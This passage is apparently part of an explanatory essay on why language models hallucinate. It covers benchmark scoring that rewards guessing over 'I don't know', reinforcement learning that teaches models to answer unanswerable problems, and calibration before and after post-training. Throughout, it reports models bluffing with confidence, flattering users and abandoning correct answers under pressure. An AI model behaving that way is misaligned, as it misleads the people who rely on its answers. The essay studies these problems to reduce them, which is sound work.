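Examiners have long used such penalties, for instance in Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Research on hallucination has used them too, but mostly without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the rule: answer only if you are more than $t$ confident, because an error loses $t/(1-t)$ points, a correct answer earns one and "I don't know" earns none. The *Nature* version calls such a question "open rubric". Its experiments use an equivalent rule that is easier to explain, in which an error earns nothing and declining earns $t$ points.

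Stating the threshold matters because no single penalty suits every use. Kalai and colleagues note that expanding an acronym wrongly does less harm than misstating how many people a lift can carry. If a test hides its penalty, a model that guesses often beats a more cautious one only when the penalty is small, and developers can keep arguing about which penalty is fair. When the question states the threshold, one model can be the best at every threshold, by guessing freely when it is 0 and rarely when it is 0.9. The choice of threshold can then be somewhat arbitrary, because the test measures whether the model adjusts to it.

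The researchers also want these rules added to the tests that developers already compete on. Good hallucination tests exist, but they have had little effect because a developer who improves on one of them may lose points on many other tests.

### How the main tests grade "I don't know"

To support that claim, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten tests from four popular leaderboards. Nine mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for declining to answer. Those nine include GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU-Pro (a broad multiple-choice exam), a competition mathematics test, SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 questions from dozens of fields).

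The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Even there, a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair response with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" may score below an answer that is partly made up. Several of the other tests also use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept a wrong answer, which raises the expected score from bluffing a little.

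Ten tests are a small sample, and some fit the argument better than others. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions such as writing at least 300 words without commas, which involve no facts to be unsure about. HELM, the collection behind one of the four leaderboards, also includes tests outside its main ranking that accept "I don't know". But the nine tests are among those that developers quote when they release a model, so the survey describes the scores by which companies are publicly compared, though not how companies score models in private.

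### Two OpenAI models with similar accuracy

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, compares o4-mini with the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The comparison shows how much an accuracy score can leave out. The first three rows are OpenAI's figures, and the others are calculated from them.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
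|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Prudence | 74% | 25% |
| Error share of non-correct responses | 33% | 99% |
| Attempted answers that are right | 46% | 24% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −0.04 | −0.51 |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than the newer model but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. The two models score equally if each wrong answer loses about 0.04 points, and any larger penalty puts the newer model ahead. The newer model is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks 25 wrong answers do more harm than one right answer does good.

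OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* says that a model should ideally answer as many questions correctly as it can while keeping wrong answers to a minimum, and the test records questions "not attempted" separately. But accuracy is still often the headline figure, and Kalai and colleagues cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example.

The comparison doesn't show that scoring made o4-mini guess. The models belong to different generations, and OpenAI presumably changed many things between them. The comparison also poses a problem for the argument, because OpenAI released the more cautious model while the leaderboards still rewarded guessing, so developers can resist the incentive.

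### Which scoring favours a more careful method

Kalai and colleagues' experiment in the *Nature* paper addresses a narrower question, whether test scores would encourage a developer to use a working method for reducing hallucination. They chose a simple method in which the model answers a question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it declines to answer. They tried this with four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each cell shows the average score without the method, then with it.

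| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

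The first column is ordinary accuracy, and subtracting the second column from it gives the error rate. The method lowers accuracy for every model, but it also prevents many errors. For GPT-5, the error rate falls from 44% to 14%, while accuracy falls by 7 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss the reduction in errors and reject the method.

In the other three columns the method helps every model. The penalty is hidden in the second column, so the method can raise scores when errors lose a point even if the models aren't told the rule. Stating the rule matters in the third column, where errors carry no penalty. There the researchers told the models always to give their best guess and changed the method to match. When a model's two answers disagreed, it picked the better one instead of declining to answer. The gains in that column therefore come from a different procedure,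 and they are only one or two points.

Stating the scoring rule also changed the models' behaviour without further training. Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% of the questions right when it was free to decline and 46% when the prompt told it to guess. With a stated penalty of 1 for errors, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini on accuracy once the prompt told both to guess.

The models adjusted much less than they should have. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the method, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although the prompt had made it clear that answering would raise the expected score only if the chance of being right was above 75%. Stating the penalty doesn't help much if a model's estimates of its own accuracy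 are wrong.

### The same incentive during training

Nobody trained a model in that experiment. The argument about leaderboards concerns which models and methods developers select, and OpenAI says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward could cause them directly, because the same scoring adjusts the model itself. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, described this training on the company's podcast as "You got this right, have a cookie", according to IBM Think. The model never gets a reward for saying that it doesn't know.

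In the earlier GRPO example of eight responses, "I don't know" had the same advantage as a wrong answer, −0.58, while the seven attempts, two of them right, averaged +0.08. Training therefore makes attempts more likely and declining less likely. A group with no right answers gives no training signal, so the direct pressure to guess comes from questions that the model sometimes gets right. The tendency to guess then has to generalize to questions that the model can't answer at all.

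In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) found that guessing does spread. They built a set of mathematics problems that look ordinary but have no answer because information is missing or ambiguous. Standard reinforcement learning on mathematics cut the rate at which models declined these problems by more than 80% in some cases. The models had learned to give a number even when the problem didn't determine one.

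The researchers then made 10% of the training problems unanswerable, so that declining was sometimes the correct response. This restored much of the lost caution with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems, and the improvement carried over to factual questions. The result supports the view that rewards influence how much models bluff, but it suggests adding questions for which "I don't know" is the right answer, whereas Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for errors. Either change can make declining the better choice for the model. It is easier to reward a model for spotting that a problem lacks information than for recognising that its memory of a fact is unreliable, because whoever removed the information knows that the model should decline.

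Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found similar results in a broader test. They tested 20 models on *AbstentionBench*, their collection of 20 datasets with questions that have no known answer, leave out necessary details, rest on false premises or ask about outdated information. Tuning for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects such tuning concentrates on. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. A carefully written system prompt helped but didn't solve the problem.

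These comparisons between reasoning models and ordinary ones can't isolate the effect of the reward, since developers also change the training examples when they tune a model for reasoning. OpenAI's own models also don't all fit the pattern. In its first SimpleQA results, the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini declined more questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did. OpenAI suggested that reasoning might help them identify questions they couldn't answer. Its later reasoning model o4-mini declined almost no questions, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined half. Song, Shi and Zhao's experiment is better evidence that the reward matters because it compares models before and after a known change, though it tested only models far smaller than the leading ones.

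### Would people use a model that declines?

A company might keep a model that guesses even if every leaderboard began penalizing errors. Raters tend to mark down hedged answers, and customers may leave an assistant that declines half of their hard questions for one that always answers. Kate Soule, who directs product management for IBM's Granite models, said on the company's podcast that a model that says "I don't know" to everything isn't very useful either, according to IBM Think. She wants better tests to help developers choose a point between always answering and never answering.

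The proposal leaves room for that choice. With a threshold of 0, the model gives its best guess, which may be what someone wants when brainstorming, and a developer can pick a higher threshold for medical questions. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague, and without numbers it doesn't settle whether a model should answer when it is 60% sure.

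A harder problem is that people almost never state a threshold. The researchers concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use. A model could follow every stated threshold and still bluff in ordinary conversation, where no one mentions a penalty. To be useful there, it would have to judge from context how much an error would matter, and tests with stated thresholds don't measure that ability. The researchers suggest that tests with unstated but suitable penalties could, though they admit it would be difficult to agree on how serious different harms are.

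The scoring also has only three outcomes. "I would guess 1987" counts as an answer, and if it is wrong it gets the same score as a wrong answer stated with confidence, although it misleads people far less. A model trained to do well under these rules might learn to decline to answer when a tentative answer would have been more helpful. The researchers say they kept the three categories for simplicity and would like tests that handle hedged answers.

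### What caution costs to compute

Determining when to decline may also take extra computation, which companies pay for with every question. The method in the *Nature* experiment generates two answers and compares them, while an ordinary chatbot generates only one. For a popular assistant, that is a large expense for an improvement that lowers its accuracy score.

OpenAI replies that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. Given a question in Māori, a small model with no Māori can answer "I don't know", while a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The example is right about complete ignorance, but most of the difficulty arises from partial knowledge. Calibration also isn't enough for deciding which questions to decline, since a model can be calibrated while giving every answer the same confidence. The model has to distinguish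 its likely errors from its likely successes. That may still take little computation if the model already has the necessary information and only needs to use it, but the claim about calibration doesn't establish this.

### How much of the blame belongs to the tests

Benchmarks are only one influence on how a model behaves. BigScience's instruction tuning of BLOOMz used no reward, yet it replaced non-answers with errors, and human raters themselves prefer confident answers. Hallucination rates have also fallen substantially since the early models, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, even though nearly all the main tests gave no credit for declining to answer.

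The researchers argue that methods for reducing hallucination already exist and that accuracy scores slow their adoption, but they don't claim that scoring explains everything. The experiment with four models shows that the scores would discourage at least one such method. It doesn't measure how often developers have rejected a method for that reason, and neither paper documents such decisions. The claim about incentives is therefore well supported, but the claim that leaderboards are the main reason bluffing persists is still a plausible guess about how companies behave.

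The incentive to guess may also remain as models improve. With a search engine, some models already approach full marks on simple factual tests. But Kalai and colleagues argue that a search sometimes finds nothing reliable, and that a test without penalties still rewards guessing in those cases. Some questions, such as the birthday of someone who never made it public, have no available answer however good the model is.

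### Changes to scoring by 2026

At least one large developer, Anthropic, has started to report a score that penalizes errors. Kalai and colleagues cite its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which includes a "net score" that gives 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Under this rule, guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%. Kalai and colleagues consider this threshold arguably better than zero but not right for every use, and they suggest adding the scoring rule to the prompt.

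Reports on new models rarely cover calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports for nine model families, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on dozens of tests, but none reported calibration. The researchers offer this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included calibration figures, but later releases did not.

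They propose that every leaderboard add a column for calibration and that reviewers treat its absence as a flaw. This would be easy for most current tests, since it requires only a confidence score and a verdict of right or wrong for each answer. They consider this compatible with the penalties that Kalai and colleagues want, and it would capture degrees of confidence that a choice between answering and declining leaves out. But a model that guesses would still rank first despite its poor calibration, so developers would still have a reason to build one if they mostly chase the headline number, as Kalai and colleagues believe.

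## The view that post-training makes models more truthful on balance

Leading models produce falsehoods much less often than they did in 2022, even though raters dislike hedging and most tests reward guessing. Defenders of post-training credit it with part of the improvement. A base model asked a factual question often repeats a myth or drifts off topic, and training on human feedback can help it make better use of the information it learned in pretraining. Post-training turns some non-answers into errors, but on this view it turns more errors into correct answers or abstentions.

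The cleanest evidence comes from comparing the same model before and after post-training, and much of it dates from 2022 and 2023. Models released in 2026 do even better, but they differ from earlier models in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from post-training.

### InstructGPT and invented facts

Ouyang and colleagues made InstructGPT by post-training GPT-3, so the differences between the two come from that training. On tasks where the answer should use only a supplied text, such as summarising an article, GPT-3 added details that weren't in the text 41% of the time, and InstructGPT did so 21% of the time.

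OpenAI also tested InstructGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021 to elicit popular misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles a lot causes arthritis. A response counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" counts, and evaluators separately record whether the response is informative. InstructGPT's responses were both truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3's. Lin and colleagues had chosen many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, which puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but OpenAI reported equally strong results on the other questions. The smallest InstructGPT model, however, did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size.

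In another version of the test, the prompt told the models to respond "I have no comment" when they weren't certain. InstructGPT then tended to give an uninformative answer rather than a false one, and it did this better than GPT-3. The study by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues could not detect this kind of improvement.

OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to reward epistemic humility, and its researchers suspected that this was partly why the model sometimes hedged on simple questions with clear answers. The bias against hedging in the OpenAssistant data may therefore depend on who the raters are and what their instructions say, both of which developers can change.

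InstructGPT's results seem to conflict with those for LLaMA and BLOOM, whose tuned versions gave more wrong answers than their base versions. The difference is probably due to the choice of questions. A base model often responds to an anagram with irrelevant text, and tuning replaces these non-answers with attempts, which can be wrong. When asked about a popular myth, a base model often repeats it, so there are many errors for tuning to correct and few non-answers that it could turn into wrong answers.

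### The alignment tax

Post-training also made the models worse at some tasks. After ordinary PPO, they scored below GPT-3 on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing sensible endings for short passages (HellaSwag) and translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, a loss of ability that accompanies better behaviour and may discourage developers from training models this way. Some of this loss also makes the models less truthful, because a model with worse reading comprehension gives more wrong answers about the text it is given.

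The researchers reduced the tax by mixing pretraining back into the reinforcement learning:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) \;+\; \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pre}}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

The first two terms are the usual RLHF objective. In the third, $z$ is a piece of text from the pretraining data $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pre}}$, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly training rewards the model for predicting such text well. This version, called InstructGPT, recovered much of the performance lost in PPO training. It scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but lower on SQuAD, DROP and translation.

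Raising $\beta$, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, worked less well. Even a $\beta$ 100 times the usual value did not fully restore the reading scores, and it lowered the reward. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to responses to users' prompts, so it can't preserve skills those prompts rarely require, whereas pretraining text covers almost everything.

### Why a base model is a poor standard of honesty

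When a base model fails to answer a question, it is often rambling rather than being cautious. In OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, for example, GPT-3 is asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responds with more requests of the same kind.

When a base model does answer, it imitates what people tend to write in that context. If the prompt reads like a post on a conspiracy forum, the most probable continuation is more conspiracy theory. A model that predicts text better can therefore be less truthful, and Lin and colleagues found that the largest models they tested were generally the worst.

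Suppose that 60% of the answers people have written to a question repeat a myth. A base model that imitates those answers faithfully also repeats the myth 60% of the time, even if it has learned the truth from other text. Now suppose that raters know the truth and the reward model scores the true answer 2 points higher. With $\beta = 1$, tuning reduces the odds of the myth from 1.5 to 0.2, so the model repeats it only 17% of the time. By the same formula, a slight preference for confident guesses makes a model guess more. Here it favours the truth because the raters recognise the error, which they are more likely to do with a well-known myth than with a wrong date in the life of an obscure composer.

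### GPT-4's factuality training

To reduce factual errors in GPT-4, OpenAI collected ChatGPT responses that users had flagged as not factual and trained its reward models on these and other labelled comparisons, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). For errors about a supplied text, GPT-4 itself produced the data. It answered a prompt, listed the hallucinations in its answer and rewrote the answer without them. If a further check found no hallucinations in the rewrite, OpenAI kept the original and the rewrite as a training pair.

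The finished GPT-4 model scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding hallucination on open questions in OpenAI's internal tests, and 29 points higher when working from supplied texts. Those figures compare two generations, so they can't separate the effect of post-training from that of a stronger base model. OpenAI's TruthfulQA results separate the two effects because they include the GPT-4 base model, which did only slightly better than GPT-3.5. The large improvement came after RLHF.

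RLHF barely changed GPT-4's exam scores. The base model averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions and the RLHF model 74.0%. Post-training therefore seems to have added little knowledge, but it made GPT-4 more likely to choose a true answer over a common misconception. OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report also shows that post-training made the model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy.

### Leading models without search

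*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that records abstentions separately from errors. Its 6,000 questions cover six fields, including law, health and software engineering, and measure what models can recall without looking anything up. The score, which runs from −100 to 100, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all responses that are not correct, including abstentions.

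In November 2025, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 each answered 39% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 57% accuracy with a score of 20. The score is the percentage of correct responses minus the percentage of wrong ones, so 37% of GPT-5.5's responses were wrong. Artificial Analysis reported similar accuracy for Google's Gemini 3 Pro (56%) and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro (55%), but The Decoder reported in *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that the newer model's hallucination rate was 38 points lower.

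Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy. On the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%) and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score (54). The table combines the published figures with others calculated from them.

| Model | Test version | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Prudence | Error share of non-correct responses |
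|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 51% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 61% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 56% | 38% | 6% | 62% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 78% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 63% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 78% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 95% | 11% |

Some rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding. Prudence is slightly too high here because it counts partly right answers as avoidant. The last two rows aren't directly comparable with the others, but most models score lower on the revised test, so the change of questions is unlikely to explain the rise in the best score from 33 in April to 54.

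### Knowing more and bluffing less

A model can make fewer errors by knowing more answers or by declining more often when it doesn't know. If $a$ is its accuracy and $u$ its error share of non-correct responses, its rate of wrong answers is

$$w = (1-a)\,u$$

GPT-5 answered 49% of questions wrongly (0.61 × 0.81), and GPT-5.5 answered 37% wrongly (0.43 × 0.86). GPT-5.5 made fewer errors because it answered more questions correctly, 57% compared with 39%. But when it didn't give the right answer, it was slightly more likely to give a wrong one instead of declining to answer, 86% of the time compared with 81%. Zhou and colleagues described the same pattern in models up to 2023, and it persists in this leading 2026 model even though total errors have fallen.

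The two Gemini models differ in the opposite way. The newer model's accuracy is only about one point lower, but $u$ fell from 0.87 to 0.49, which cut wrong answers from 38% to 22% of all responses. The newer model must therefore have declined to answer mainly where it would otherwise have been wrong.

This makes the Gemini comparison better evidence for post-training than the GPT one. Knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, as GPT-4's unchanged exam scores suggest, while developers can use post-training to change what a model does when it has no answer. Crediting post-training for Gemini's improvement is still an inference, since we can't tell from the test scores what Google changed. The improvement may also be narrow. In The Decoder's own fact-checking test, Gemini 3.1 Pro verified only about a quarter of the statements it was given, fewer than Gemini 3 Pro and far fewer than Claude Opus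 4.6 or GPT-5.2. A model that has become more reluctant to commit to an answer might do worse on such a task, but so would one with weaker research skills.

The leading models of late 2026 still make very different trade-offs between giving more right answers and giving fewer wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point, Claude is the better choice when a wrong answer loses less than about 0.54 points, and Gemini is better when the penalty is larger. When Gemini answers, it is right about 93% of the time, compared with 76% for Claude.

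Gemini 4 Argon, an earlier Google model, has a hallucination rate of 4%, against 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, although Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the frontier model least likely to hallucinate. Argon's score is not among the top three, so it can't be above about 46. With so few errors, a score that low means its accuracy is below 50%. Argon avoids errors by leaving at least half of the questions without a full answer.

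This caution helped Google in the rankings. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, attributes the model's rise on Artificial Analysis' overall intelligence index partly to fewer hallucinations. At least one prominent leaderboard therefore rewards developers for reducing bluffing, contrary to the general pattern that Kalai and colleagues described. Not every developer has responded to that incentive. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports hallucination rates from 22% to 94% across 26 top models on one benchmark.

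### What search changes

Many chat assistants now look things up before they answer. This can hide how much a model would invent on its own, so results with search say less about its training. HalluHard, a test by researchers in Switzerland and Germany, measures both conditions. It starts from 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and a second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions each time. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives these hallucination rates:

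| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 60% | About 30% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking has a lower fabrication rate than Claude Opus 4.5 without search but a higher one with it. A user who compares the two products with search on could therefore wrongly conclude that Claude Opus 4.5 also has the lower rate without search.

Search prevents invented sources more effectively than invented content. On the research questions, it reduced the share of Claude's references that failed an existence check from 38.6% to 7%, and the share of claims that the cited source didn't support from 83.9% to 29.5%. A reader who only checks that a cited paper exists would miss most of the remaining errors.

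These rates are far higher than the AA-Omniscience figures, partly because the questions are deliberately hard and require long, detailed answers. If each claim in an answer has an independent 95% chance of being right, a ten-claim answer has about a 60% chance of being error-free. Reasoning helped somewhat in HalluHard, but models that reasoned more also wrote longer answers with more claims, and so more chances for error. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its chat model.

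### Old weaknesses in newer models

The broadest evidence of improvement comes from *The shelf life of LLM findings*, by the Stanford researchers Queen and Zou (2026). They repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to the effect size and divided the line's value in September 2026 by the effect size in the original paper. They classed a finding as expired if this ratio was a fifth or less.

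By this measure, 22 of the findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger. One expired finding was that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews in 2023 did not exist. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented a citation. A finding can count as expired while the problem remains, since a rate of 11% would still have met the definition here. But Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, notes that the rate for the leading models is at or close to zero.

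Hallucinations about niche subjects and invented software package names are among the problems that have weakened but not disappeared. This fits the HalluHard results, in which Claude Opus 4.5 without search still gave many bad references on harder questions. It also fits the view that models mostly invent things where their training text contained little information.

UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references*, relaying a report in *Nature*, puts the average life of an effect at about 16 months. That average can only cover the findings that had expired, which were fewer than half. UA.News also notes that the researchers published the study online themselves and that it had not been peer-reviewed.

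The choice of findings is also biased toward showing progress. Papers about language models attract citations when they report a striking failure, and striking results often look weaker when someone repeats the experiment. The 50 findings date from late 2022 to late 2025, so they can't include weaknesses that first appeared in 2026 models.

Invented references have meanwhile become more common in published research. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found that one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a work that doesn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023 (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). This can be true even if newer models invent references less often. Many more researchers now write with AI, some of them use older models, and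 those who published in early 2026 mostly used models from 2025 or before. A tenfold rise in careless use would outweigh even a large fall in how often each model invents a reference.

### Which kinds of sycophancy faded

Six of the Stanford study's eleven findings on sycophancy and deception no longer held, including the tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user objects. Reports on the study said that sycophancy had grown, but the only effect that grew was praise that follows the user's stated preference. This is better for factual reliability than the opposite result, because a model that gives up a right answer under pressure replaces a truth with a falsehood. Someone who wants an honest opinion of a business plan may prefer the opposite.

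*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found less change over time. It measured whether models give people more reasons for their views than against them. Every model did, and every model also agreed with participants and flattered them on average. The upward trend since 2024 is slight and may be due to chance (p = 0.136). The two studies measured different behaviour, so this result doesn't refute Queen and Zou's, but it doesn't support a claim that sycophancy in general is rising.

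### How much of the gain is due to post-training

Queen and Zou relate each weakness to a model's release date, but newer models differ from older ones in many ways. GPT-6.1 Sol differs from GPT-3.5 in its training text, its use of reasoning, its post-training and, almost certainly, its size. Any of these could explain why it invents fewer references. To isolate the effect of post-training, researchers would have to test the base version of the same model, using a prompt with solved examples, including one that shows when to decline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the base versions of their leading models.

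Post-training also includes different kinds of training, which can have opposite effects on truthfulness. Training on factuality comparisons pushed GPT-4 towards the truth, while the mathematics training that Song, Shi and Zhao studied taught models to answer unanswerable problems. If a model has had both kinds, we can't tell from its error rate whether either one helped.

The net effect also depends on what people ask. In the invented example from earlier, tuning reduces wrong answers from 60% to 17% on questions that invite the model to repeat a myth, but raises them from 30% to 45% on questions where the base model often rambles. Total errors then fall only if more than about 26% of the questions are of the first kind. A developer could improve the result on either kind by finding raters who recognise more errors or by rewarding the model for declining when it doesn't know.

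## Whether post-training destroys a model's knowledge of its own uncertainty or hides it

A model can decline the right questions only if something in it separates the questions it is likely to answer correctly from those it is likely to get wrong. Base models do this well. On short questions, the probability a base model gives its answer is often close to the fraction of answers with that probability that are correct. After post-training, these probabilities are usually too high.

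Post-training may only hide a model's information about its own uncertainty, leaving it in the network but not in the output. Developers can then recover it by asking the model a different question, correcting the probabilities or doing a little extra training. If post-training has destroyed the information, no prompt will bring it back, and developers have to retrain the model to estimate which of its answers are likely to be correct.

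Suppose that before post-training a model assigns a probability of 60% to its answer to one yes-or-no question and 90% to its answer to another. If it assigns 73% and 99.6% afterwards, it is overconfident, but the second answer still has the higher probability and a fixed formula can restore the old numbers. If it assigns 99% to both, these probabilities no longer show the difference. Any trace of it would have to come from the model's reply to another question or from its internal activity. ECE alone can't distinguish these cases.

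### Why reward concentrates probability

Suppose a model has to name the birthplace of a minor composer, and in similar cases the answer is Vienna 60% of the time, Prague 30% and Linz 10%. Pretraining minimises the average loss

$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

where $q_k$ is how often answer $k$ is right and $p_k$ is the probability the model gives it. The loss is smallest when the two are equal. Matching the frequencies gives a loss of 0.90, while putting 98% on Vienna and 1% on each of the others gives 1.85. Pretraining therefore pushes the model towards calibration.

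An outcome reward of one point for a right answer has a different optimum. The average reward is $\sum_k q_k p_k$, so a model that matches the frequencies scores 0.46 and one that always says Vienna scores 0.60. Training that maximises this reward raises the probability of Vienna to 100%, although Vienna is right only 60% of the time. The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits the shift but may not prevent it. If each answer's reward is its chance of being right and the penalty's weight $\beta$ is 0.1, the exact solution gives Vienna 97%. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) points out that RLHF has the same tendency, except that it concentrates probability on the answers people prefer.

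"Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different tokens, so calibrated token probabilities don't guarantee calibrated answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated by this measure, although nobody had trained them for it.

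Nakkiran and colleagues explain why pretraining should produce calibrated models. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering the probability of its top answers would reduce the training loss, so pretraining should already have made that change. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvements remain. They have only partial proofs that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy to learn, and that this one is easy when the model can predict its own answer before it starts writing. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration in models trained on rewards. In tests on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and post-trained models were not.

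### Evidence from 2022 and 2023

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training. It plots the probability GPT-4 gave to each answer option against how often that option was right, using part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The base model was highly calibrated, and post-training made its calibration significantly worse. Lost subject knowledge is unlikely to be the cause, because GPT-4's average exam score hardly changed. But the comparison can't show whether post-training removed the model's information about its own uncertainty or only exaggerated the probabilities it gave.

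An earlier experiment at Anthropic suggested that RLHF mostly exaggerates a model's confidence. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that models trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated, but that a single temperature setting, $T = 2.5$, largely fixed their calibration on three tests. A temperature $T$ replaces each probability $p_i$ with one proportional to $p_i^{1/T}$, so a value above 1 makes the model less confident. At $T = 2.5$, a probability of 99% on a two-option question becomes 86%, and 90% becomes 71%.

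The formula for RLHF shows when such a repair can work. If the reward for each answer is $c \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so that answers the starting model finds likelier score higher, then the trained model is

$$\pi^* \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1 + c/\beta}$$

and a temperature of $1 + c/\beta$ restores the original probabilities exactly. If the reward also favours something unrelated to the truth, such as a famous place name, the distortion differs from question to question and no single temperature can remove it. Kadavath and colleagues called their test a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that temperature can't repair. Developers have since made reinforcement learning a much larger part of training.

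Chat users usually can't see or adjust these probabilities, so Tian and colleagues asked the models how confident they were. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA (trivia) and SciQ (school science), and all of TruthfulQA. As a baseline, they sampled ten answers to each question and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. They then asked for four guesses, each with a probability, and used the guess with the highest probability. Each cell shows the ECE for the sampling baseline, then for the stated probabilities.

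| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 → 0.054 | 0.256 → 0.065 | 0.451 → 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 → 0.041 | 0.219 → 0.056 | 0.445 → 0.198 |
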